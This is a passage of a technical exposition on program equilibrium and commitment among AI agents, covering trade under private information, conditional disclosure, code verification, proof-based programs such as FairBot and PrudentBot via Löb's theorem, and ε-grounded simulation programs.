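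The players in these games know one another's payoffs. Suppose instead that a seller owns an item worth *c* to her, and a buyer values it at *v*. Each knows only their own value, and each value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which creates a gain of *v* − *c*. The possible gain averages 1/6 over all cases, including those where they should not trade.

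In a *split-the-difference auction*, the buyer submits a bid and the seller submits an asking price at the same time. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade halfway between the two. Bidding a little below *v* costs the buyer only trades that would have brought him almost nothing, and lowers the price of all the others. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than *c*. In one equilibrium, both follow linear rules:

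- The buyer bids (2/3)*v* + 1/12.
- The seller asks for (2/3)*c* + 1/4.

The buyer's rule follows from the seller's asking prices, which are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises his bid *b* slightly, he gains extra trades worth *v* − *b* each. But he also pays half the increase on every trade he would have made anyway, and the number of those trades is proportional to *b* − 1/4. The two effects balance when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives *b* = (2/3)*v* + 1/12. A similar calculation gives the seller's rule.

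Under these rules, the two trade only if *v* is at least *c* + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 will bid about 0.48 and ask for about 0.58, and so miss a worthwhile trade. The difference *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* when positive, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. If every worthwhile trade took place, the integral would start at 0 and the average gain would be 1/6. The auction therefore realizes about 84 percent of the possible gain. The trades it misses are the least valuable 7 in 16 of the worthwhile ones.

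More computing power would not help, because neither trader has made a mistake. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if the traders' possible values overlap as they do here, both traders are free to refuse, and nobody adds money from outside. In this example, the most that any rules can achieve under these conditions is 9/64. Varian's general version of the Vickrey auction would make honesty a dominant strategy, but the buyer would pay only *c* while the seller received *v*. A central authority would have to supply the difference, which is the entire gain from the trade.

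Commitment devices can convey private information when the players' interests agree. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure buried with equal probability in one of three places. Alice lives at the first and Bob at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They can dig it up only if they both go to the right place. Without communication, they succeed at most two times in three. Suppose each can choose between two devices. A stubborn device sends its owner home. A flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other player's device is stubborn, and to the third place if that device is flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always find it.

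A buyer and a seller each gain by misleading the other. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) considers players who can make conditional commitments after they learn their private information. The payoffs they can reach in equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that satisfy *interim individual rationality* (players with any given private information expect at least as much as the others could hold them to) and *incentive compatibility* (no player would gain by misreporting that information). Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit applies to all payoffs that satisfy these conditions, so commitment alone cannot raise the traders' average gain above 9/64.

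### Revealing information only to those who reciprocate

Lying is impossible if the players can prove what they know. When proof is easy to provide, everyone often ends up disclosing everything. For example, the seller with the best product proves its quality. Buyers then assume that the remaining products are worse, so the seller with the next-best product has a reason to provide proof too. Economists call this *unraveling*. Unraveling can stop early if the proof exposes something the other side could exploit.

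*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. For illustration, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so it will accept 0.7 or more if strong and 0.1 or more if weak. If country 1 thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the army is strong, its best offer is 0.1, which gives it 0.82 on average, compared with 0.3 if it offers 0.7. The countries therefore go to war whenever country 2 is strong.

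Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also find a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 1 would then offer only 0.7, which is no better for country 2 than fighting. A strong country 2 therefore gains nothing from inspection and could lose a lot.

Di Giovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses private information only to other devices that will disclose theirs and act as agreed. Country 2 could open its bases if country 1 is bound to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.8 to a strong opponent. Each side would then be 0.1 better off than in a war. Country 2's device would punish any other device and reveal nothing to it, because an opponent that knew the information might be able to avoid the punishment. According to Di Giovanni and Clifton, in 2012 the economists Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had already studied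 contracts that disclose private information and punish those that do not reciprocate. But those contracts disclose unconditionally, which leaves the punisher open to exploitation and reduces the range of payoffs that players can sustain.

With conditional disclosure, players can reach every feasible payoff that meets the interim individual rationality condition, including every efficient one. Payoffs no longer need to be incentive compatible. The buyer and seller could use programs that reveal *v* and *c* to each other and trade at the midpoint price whenever *v* is greater, which would achieve the full 1/6. Some traders would still prefer secrecy. For example, a seller whose cost is 0 averages 0.25 this way, but about 0.28 in the split-the-difference auction. She agrees to disclose only because the buyer's program will not trade with a program that hides its owner's cost.

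Di Giovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that does not require an exact match. It runs the other players' programs to check whether they would disclose and cooperate in return. With a small probability ε, it cooperates or discloses without completing these checks, which prevents the programs from simulating one another forever. An opponent can exploit this slightly. If ε is 1 percent, a designer who switches to another program can gain at most about 2 percent of the game's highest payoff.

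All of this assumes that a player can prove its private information. A buying agent can show the price limit stored in its memory, but its owner may have entered a limit below what the item is worth to them. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023), Sun, Stephenson and colleagues warn that users may misreport information to their own agents for strategic reasons. The item's true value to the owner then remains private, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result applies again.

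### Knowing that the code shown is the code that runs

Without the shared computer that Tennenholtz assumed, Alice could show Bob a program that cooperates and run another that defects. Di Giovanni and Clifton say this is an obstacle to using their programs, and that sharing code may also reveal private information before the other side has disclosed anything. Designers could keep private data separate from the code that uses it and share only the code. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that releases only their chosen actions and the information they have agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Both designers still have to trust the box, although it doesn't make decisions for the agents as a mediator would.

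A *smart contract* is a program that many computers on a blockchain network store and run, so anyone can read the code and check the results. It can bind Alice and Bob in matters it controls, such as money they have deposited. Neither can secretly replace the code, although some contracts allow later changes. A smart contract cannot make Alice deliver goods or verify whether a report about the outside world is true.

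A contract can also run exactly as written and still let others exploit its users. Sun and colleagues describe how the parties that put transactions in order on a blockchain can see other users' transactions first and insert their own just before or after them. They compare this to an auctioneer who looks at the bids in a second-price auction and then adds a false one. In the earlier telephone auction, where the carriers bid 18, 20 and 23 cents, a customer who could see the bids might add a false bid of 18.1 cents and pay that instead of 20. A carrier that expected this would no longer have a reason to bid truthfully.

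Most AI agents run on their owners' computers or on rented ones rather than on a blockchain. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular program produced a particular output, without anyone rerunning it. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs were possible for neural networks the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model far smaller than today's leading models, but that they made the computation 10 to 20 times slower.

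A cheaper approach is to monitor agents and penalize those that cheat, but the penalty has to outweigh the gain. Suppose an agent that cheats is caught nine times in ten, and when caught it gains nothing and loses a $1 million deposit. Cheating still pays on average if success brings more than $9 million. Sun and colleagues cite a case in which someone exploited such an imbalance and caused a $20 million loss. Designers could instead ask a trusted party to certify which program each agent is running, but that party could take bribes to lie, and no single agent could prove it.

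Trusted hardware offers another form of certification. A special area of a processor loads a program, keeps the computer's owner from reading or altering it, and uses a secret key built into the chip to sign a short fingerprint of the code. If this fingerprint matches that of the code Alice showed Bob, he knows which program the chip loaded, as long as he trusts the manufacturer and nobody has extracted the key. But Alice still controls what information reaches the program and can block its output. She can also switch the machine off or act through a second program on another computer. The hardware binds her only if the actions that matter require the chip's signature, for example because a bank will not release her money without it.

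Even when Bob knows exactly which program is running, he may not know what it will do. Di Giovanni and Clifton point out that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, the numbers set during training. They doubt that separately trained agents could understand one another's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated.

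## Cooperation by proof

When Bob can read Alice's program, he can sometimes prove what it will do. A program can likewise search for a mathematical proof about its opponent and choose an action according to whether it finds one. Two such programs can cooperate even if their texts differ, unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

The simplest of them is *FairBot*, which Barasz and colleagues define with one rule:

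```
IF there is a proof that the other program cooperates with me
   THEN cooperate
   ELSE defect
```

FairBot relies on a *sound* proof system, one that proves only true statements. If FairBot cooperates, there is a proof that its opponent cooperates too, so no opponent can exploit it. It defects against a program that always defects, because a sound system contains no proof that such a program cooperates. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because the proof is easy to find.

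### An apparent regress

It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they play each other. Alice's cooperates only if there is a proof that Bob's will, and Bob's cooperates only if there is a proof that Alice's will. This seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Neither program is instructed to go first, so one might expect both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect.

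Both programs cooperate, though most people expect them to defect. Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and reported in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that every one of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer. Critch and colleagues report that in later talks to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95 percent predicted defection.

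FairBot's action depends on whether a proof exists, so a theorem about proofs determines whether two FairBots both cooperate or both defect. Without the theorem, both outcomes look consistent, as they did for two players who each follow the rule "I cooperate if you cooperate."

### Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues use Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so a statement in PA can be about what a program does or whether a proof exists. Let □*p* stand for "PA proves *p*." The logician Martin Löb published this theorem in 1955:

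If PA proves □*p* → *p*, then PA proves *p*.

In words, if PA can prove that *p* is true provided that *p* has a proof, then PA can prove *p* itself.

By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove □*p* → *p* for every statement *p*, it would prove every statement, including false ones. Critch's example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture related to prime numbers. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, it is true," it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false. PA therefore cannot prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, even though anything it proves should be true. FairBot is a special case because a program that acts on a proof can make the proved statement true.

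The proof of the theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If PA proves Ψ, then *p*." Logicians construct such sentences with a trick like the one that lets a program contain its own text. Assume that PA proves □*p* → *p*.

1. Suppose that PA proves Ψ. PA can then also prove that it proves Ψ, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. From these two facts and the meaning of Ψ, PA can derive *p*.
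2. So if PA proves Ψ, it proves *p*, and by the assumption *p* is then true.
3. This conclusion, "if PA proves Ψ, then *p*," is Ψ itself. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so PA proves Ψ.
4. PA can now prove both Ψ and the fact that it proves Ψ, and *p* follows.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let *A* be the statement that Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's, and *B* the statement that Bob's cooperates with Alice's. From the two programs' code, PA can prove □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*. The rest of the argument takes three steps:

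1. If PA proves "*A* and *B*," it proves each of them separately, so □(*A* and *B*) implies both □*A* and □*B*.
2. By the two facts about the code, □*A* and □*B* imply *B* and *A*. PA therefore proves that □(*A* and *B*) implies "*A* and *B*."
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*A* and *B*."

Each program therefore has the proof it needs, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The argument does not work for defection, because FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation and defects if none exists. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without also proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

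Two FairBots are also in program equilibrium. A designer whose program faces FairBot gets 3 if both programs cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only the designer's program cooperates. The designer would get 5 only if FairBot cooperated while the designer's program defected, and no program can achieve that.

The proof uses only the two facts □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*, so it holds even if the programs have different source code or use different programming languages.

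### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 against a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if two proofs exist:

- a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The table shows the payoffs when these programs meet, with the row player's payoff first.

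| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Always cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Always defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot gains 2 points over FairBot against the unconditional cooperator and loses nothing elsewhere. Among these four programs, it is a weakly dominant choice.

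Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that exploiting a program that always cooperates need not be wrong. A person with a cold could go out and infect friends to reward the virus for not mutating into something worse. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return. Critch and colleagues add that PrudentBots might drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for programs that always defect to survive.

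PrudentBot needs its test involving a third program. Suppose PA proves that some program X cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. If X's action depends only on what PA can prove about how its opponent treats X, then X must act the same way against FairBot as against an unconditional cooperator.

### Working out what two programs do

Barasz and colleagues also wrote software that works out the outcome for any two programs of this kind, without searching for proofs. It uses a method from the logic of provability, which one can carry out by hand in rounds:

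- In round 0, every search counts as successful.
- In later rounds, a search in PA counts as successful if the statement was true in every earlier round. A search in PA+1 follows the same rule but ignores round 0.
- After enough rounds the actions stop changing, and these final actions are what the programs actually do.

| Program and opponent | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
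| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against always defects | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against always defects | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against always cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The last row shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. To cooperate with its copy, PrudentBot must prove that the copy defects against a program that always defects. The copy does this from round 1 on, but not in round 0. If PrudentBot used PA for both searches, the second search would have to take round 0 into account and would fail in round 1, so two PrudentBots would end up defecting. A proof in PA+1 can ignore round 0 because PA+1 includes the assumption that PA is consistent, so it can prove that some searches in PA fail.

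No program of this kind is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator gets a payoff of 3 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet TrollBot in practice, but they could not find a satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes it.

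### Searches that stop

FairBot as described so far cannot work as a real program, because if no proof exists, it searches forever instead of defecting. A real program has to stop after checking all proofs up to some length of *k* characters. If *k* is too small, the program defects even against an unconditional cooperator, because even the shortest proof that its opponent cooperates is longer than *k* characters.

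If FairBot can only search proofs of up to *k* characters, two copies cooperate only if a proof that they cooperate fits within that limit. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement that FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy, and let □ₖ mean "has a proof of at most *k* characters." The proof system can show from FairBot's code that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for every *k*. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem*, Critch proved that the system then has a single proof that *p*(*k*) holds for all *k* above some threshold, provided that it can write numbers compactly and check its own proofs efficiently.

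The general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular *k* lengthens it by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of *k*, which is roughly the number of digits in *k*. One billion, for example, has 30 binary digits. As *k* increases, the limit rises much faster than the length of the proof, so the proof eventually fits within it. Critch's theorem does not give the value of *k* at which this happens.

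The programs do not have to be identical or have the same limit. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it can find a proof that its opponent will, and allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Any two fair programs cooperate once both limits are large enough. He published a journal version of the bounded theorem in 2019.

### Two programs with misleading names

Critch and colleagues compare two programs that search for proofs of limited length. DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is FairBot with this limit. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

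When *k* is large, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other and two CUPODs defect, even though CUPOD seems friendlier. CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates, whereas DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects. A CUPOD defects if it finds a proof that it and its copy will both defect, so the proof system can show that if there is a short proof that both will defect, then both will defect. Löb's theorem again implies that such a proof exists, and both programs find it.

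If the limit *k* is only 10 characters, CUPOD cannot even prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. A limit of one billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is ample.

Critch and colleagues suggest that the same pattern could affect companies or governments that open their internal procedures to one another. Two organizations that cooperate until they have firm evidence of bad intentions might turn hostile once they understand each other well. Critch and colleagues recommend that such organizations first adopt policies like DUPOC's, under which they cooperate once they are confident that the other side will.

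The results do not require certainty about what the opponent will do. In one variant, a program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability *q*. When *q* is 0.9 and *k* is large, two such programs both cooperate at least 80 percent of the time, or 81 percent if their random draws are independent.

Even researchers in the field can misjudge these programs. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. In an exercise marked "easy," they ask what it does against an unconditional cooperator, and they answer that both cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove this wrong in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a proof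 that DIMCID defects almost immediately gives a proof that its cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. Finding that proof makes DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem it defects against every opponent when *k* is large.

### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which would give DUPOC's designer 5 and CUPOD's designer 0. The method of rounds gives this answer if the searches are unlimited. In round 0, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects, but from round 1 onward DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. But with limited searches, the outcome depends on the lengths of particular proofs.

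Symmetry is not quite enough to prove that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when they meet. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs should take opposite actions, and DUPOC must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a defector. But this argument assumes that the proof system treats the two actions alike, and it may not. If it represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for example, a statement about one action might have a shorter proof than the corresponding statement about the other. One program's search could then succeed while the other's failed, and both would take the same action.

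Duclaux and colleagues close this gap by specifying a proof system, S, that treats the actions alike. S consists of PA, two symbols for the actions and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof produces another valid proof of the same length. The programs' code also refers to the actions, so Duclaux and colleagues had to construct program names that change correctly when the symbols are swapped.

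If DUPOC and CUPOD have the same limit, DUPOC therefore finds a proof that CUPOD cooperates exactly when CUPOD finds a proof that DUPOC defects. There are two cases:

- If both searches succeed, DUPOC cooperates and CUPOD defects. But DUPOC has then found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which is impossible because S is sound.
- If both searches fail, each program takes its default action, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

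Only the second case is possible, so the conjecture is correct for S, whatever the value of *k*. The proof does not cover systems that treat the actions differently. The result also means that two CUPODs are not in program equilibrium when *k* is large, because either designer could switch to DUPOC and get 5 instead of 1.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language-model agents wrote most of it over about two months, but the core program would reject any proof that contained an error. Readers still have to trust that ten definitions mean what they should, in addition to those in Lean and in an existing library of mathematical logic.

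More than half of the code, about 96,000 lines, supports one step of the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The theorem requires a system that can verify its own proofs with a reasonable amount of work. Critch and colleagues assumed that this work grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, in which the work can grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the length. This bound is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with *k*.

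They then worked through all 78 pairings of 12 programs, including each program against itself. They determined the outcome in 69 cases. In the other nine, the outcome depends on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs have to be.

In one of these cases, a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's text is CUPOD's. Its search fails against DUPOC, so it cooperates. DUPOC will cooperate too if it can prove this, but the proof must show, in at most *k* symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols fails. It would therefore also show that S has no contradiction of about that length, because S could prove anything from a contradiction. S can prove this for any given length by checking every possible proof up to that length, but nobody knows whether there is a proof short enough for DUPOC to find. If there is, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC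 defects and gets 5.

The same problem affects PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited searches exists. Duclaux and colleagues construct one that uses the limit *k* for both of its searches, and prove that for large *k* it still exploits an unconditional cooperator and defects against a program that always defects. Their proof that it cooperates with DUPOC, or with its own copy, requires S to have the short proofs in question. Without those short proofs, PrudentBot and DUPOC both defect, and so do two PrudentBots. The original PrudentBot avoided this problem by using PA+1 to prove that searches in PA fail. For a program with a length limit, the only equivalent solution is a larger limit. The payoffs of 3 for PrudentBot against FairBot and against itself in the earlier table are therefore certain only for unlimited searches.

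Lean checks what the programs would do without running them, because their searches would take far too long. The same paper reports experiments with programs that have only partial information about one another.

### Cost, soundness and neural networks

The simplest way to search for a proof is to try every string of characters in order. With 64 characters to choose from, there are about 4 × 10^180 strings of length 100, and useful proofs are much longer. Caspar Oesterheld has argued that programs can cooperate with less computation by simulating one another. Critch and colleagues reply that the strings can be tried in any order, so a DUPOC that starts with the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate can stop almost immediately. They conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs that use sensible search methods, but leave this as an open problem. However, a prepared proof works only with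 opponents whose code the designer has anticipated, so a faster search may work with a narrower range of programs.

Two FairBots with different proof systems cooperate as long as both systems can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the argument from Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues note that this can work even if the two systems contradict each other. But a designer whose program uses an unsound system can be exploited. Suppose Alice's FairBot uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Adding this axiom does not produce a contradiction. Bob submits a program that cooperates only if PA proves that 0 = 1. PA does not prove this, so Bob's program defects. But the false axiom implies that PA proves everything, including 0 = 1, so Alice's FairBot can prove that Bob's program cooperates. It therefore cooperates and gets 0.

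Proofs are also much harder to apply to neural networks than to short programs. Löb's theorem helps FairBot because FairBot is only a few lines of code, so it is easy to prove that it will cooperate if it finds the right proof. A neural network's behavior depends on up to billions of parameters, and nobody knows how to prove a comparable statement about a large language model. Critch and colleagues argue that an agent need not use formal logic, as long as it can derive beliefs from other beliefs and reason about the effort this takes. They see some reason to expect highly general reasoners to have these abilities. Even so, an agent that can follow the argument for cooperation may not act on it, and its opponent would need to prove that it will. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their programs and large neural networks, and hope that research on networks' internal computations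 will help close it.

A designer could avoid the problem by letting a network suggest proofs while a short conventional program checks them and chooses the action. An opponent would then only have to reason about the short program. But the network might miss a proof that exists, and then the step from □*p* to *p* fails. The short program would therefore need a prepared proof or its own search as a fallback. The opponent could also prove nothing about any decision left to the network.

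## Cooperation by simulation and partial observation

A program that cannot prove what its opponent will do can run the opponent's code to find out. This works even on a neural network whose parameters nobody can interpret. The obvious rule is to run the opponent and copy its action, but two programs that both follow this rule never finish. Alice's program runs Bob's with Alice's code as input, just as in the game. Bob's program then runs Alice's, which runs Bob's again, and so on.

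Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the loop with a small probability ε of cooperating outright:

```
WITH PROBABILITY ε
   cooperate
OTHERWISE
   run the other program against this one and copy its action
```

Di Giovanni and Clifton later adapted this *ε-grounded program* (εGroundedFairBot in the literature) to exchange private information.

### Why the simulations stop

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit the ε-grounded program. Alice's program cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise simulates Bob's, which does the same with Alice's. The chain reaches at least *n* simulations with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. This probability approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Summing these probabilities over all *n* ≥ 1 gives the expected number of simulations, (1 − ε)/ε. If ε is 0.1, Alice's program runs nine nested simulations on average,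 and the chance that it runs 100 or more is about 3 in 100,000.

The innermost simulation cooperates outright, the one above it copies that action, and so on up to the real game, so both programs always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat, with the simulation in place of the previous round. He turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single game in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

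### How small ε must be

Suppose Bob submits the ε-grounded program and Alice submits one that defects with probability *q*. Bob's program runs Alice's on exactly the input it receives in the real game, so her program cannot tell a simulation from the game itself. The simulated copy also defects with probability *q*, and Bob's program defects with probability *r* = (1 − ε)*q*. If the random draws are independent, Alice's expected payoff with the usual payoffs is

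3(1 − *q*)(1 − *r*) + 5*q*(1 − *r*) + *qr* = 3 + 2*q* − 3*r* − *qr*.

Substituting for *r* gives 3 − (1 − 3ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

If Alice's program always defects, *q* is 1 and she gets 1 + 4ε, which is at most 3 when ε is at most 1/2. But she may do better with a program that defects only occasionally. When *q* is small, the term in *q*² is negligible, and she earns more than 3 if ε is above 1/3. For example, if ε is 0.4, always defecting earns her 2.6, while defecting one time in six earns her about 3.02. If ε is at most 1/3, she cannot earn more than 3 with any *q*, so two ε-grounded programs are in program equilibrium.

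The same limits appear in the repeated game, with the discount factor γ in place of 1 − ε. A player who defects once against Tit for Tat and then returns to cooperating gains 2 in one round and loses 3 in the next. The defection is unprofitable if γ is at least 2/3, which corresponds to ε of at most 1/3.

A smaller ε also protects the designer better but requires more computing. Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded program gets 1 − ε and its opponent gets 1 + 4ε. When ε is 0.05, these payoffs are 0.95 and 1.2, and two ε-grounded programs playing each other run 19 nested simulations on average.

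The ε-grounded program responds only to what its opponent does, so extra spaces in its opponent's source code or a different programming language make no difference. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview on program equilibrium, Oesterheld concedes that this robustness is still an intuitive idea with no formal definition, which a game theorist at a conference found strange. One difficulty is deciding how harshly to treat an opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time. The ε-grounded program responds proportionally, defecting slightly less than 5 percent of the time.

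### Which robust programs cooperate with one another

Designers who work separately may choose different methods, so a program that simulates may meet one that searches for proofs. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that they can still cooperate. Consider the ε-grounded program against FairBot:

1. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, FairBot cooperates.
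2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. A proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and both programs cooperate.

A third program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's. Against the ε-grounded program, this proof doesn't require Löb's theorem, because the implication follows directly from that program's code.

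PrudentBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program defects against an unconditional defector. The ε-grounded program does so only with probability 1 − ε, so Oesterheld changes PrudentBot to accept a proof that this probability is at least some threshold θ. If θ is no higher than 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. Otherwise, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded program almost always copies it.

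Any two of these four programs are in equilibrium if ε is small enough. In Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5, so ε can be as high as 2/3. The note mostly leaves out limits on proof length, so it does not settle the cases involving PrudentBot that Duclaux and colleagues left open. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the four.

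### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. If it simulates both with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperates outright, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow when ε is below 1/2. A program halts if it cooperates outright or if both of its simulations halt, so its probability of halting, *h*, satisfies *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². For ε below 1/2, the relevant solution is *h* = ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.1, the program halts with probability 1/9.

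Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this problem, and Cooper and colleagues show that it is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defection is a suitable response to any defection. It fails in their game where player 1 can transfer money between players 2 and 3. If player 2 defects in a simulation, player 1's program cannot determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3, so it may take money from the wrong player.

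In their solution, each program sets the depth of its simulations in advance. All programs receive the same sequence of random numbers, and each counts the numbers before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.60, 0.31, 0.82, 0.04. The count is three, so the program treats the game as the fourth round of an imaginary repeated game. To reconstruct the first round, it runs every program on the sequence starting from 0.04. For the second, it starts from 0.82, and for the third, from 0.31. Each simulated program has a lower count than the one that runs it, so the process ends.

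The program can now detect who defected first and punish that player. It can follow any strategy for a repeated game, including one that uses the shared random numbers as a coin toss. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs, showing that the programs can sustain every average payoff the players could reach with a shared coin, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax value.

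The programs halt with probability 1, but the number of simulations multiplies at each level, and the expected running time is infinite if at least two of the programs have an ε below 1/2. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores and reuses each result has a finite expected running time. This time grows only as a power of 1/ε if the program's strategy is quick to compute.

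### What simulation cannot detect

Without shared random numbers, each program has to draw its own, and some cooperative outcomes are no longer possible. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any defect, up to two of the defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.
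- A single lawyer costs the client 1 piece and cannot stop a defector.

Any two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by hiring lawyers, so Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can sustain payoffs of 10 each, but programs that rely on simulation cannot. Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, and whose random draw comes out the same way in every round that another pirate's program simulates. Each of the others then sees defection with probability at most 3/4, however many rounds it simulates, and one may see it when the other does not. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9 times in 16, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages exceed the 10 it would get by cooperating.

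A simulation shows only what a program did with one set of random numbers, so a program that sometimes defects may cooperate when simulated. An exact-copy program avoids this weakness because it compares text, and such a program's text differs from its own even when that program cooperates.

Running more simulations helps in some games. Suppose Alice has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bob, who then receives $6 and can return $4 or keep everything. If Alice's program simulates Bob's once and sends the money only if the simulated program returns the $4, Bob earns (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) on average when his program keeps everything with probability *q*. This is $2.25 when *q* is 1/4, more than the $2 he earns by always returning the money, so he gains by cheating sometimes. If Alice's program requires Bob's to return the $4 in two independent simulations, he earns (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) on average,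 which is never more than $2.

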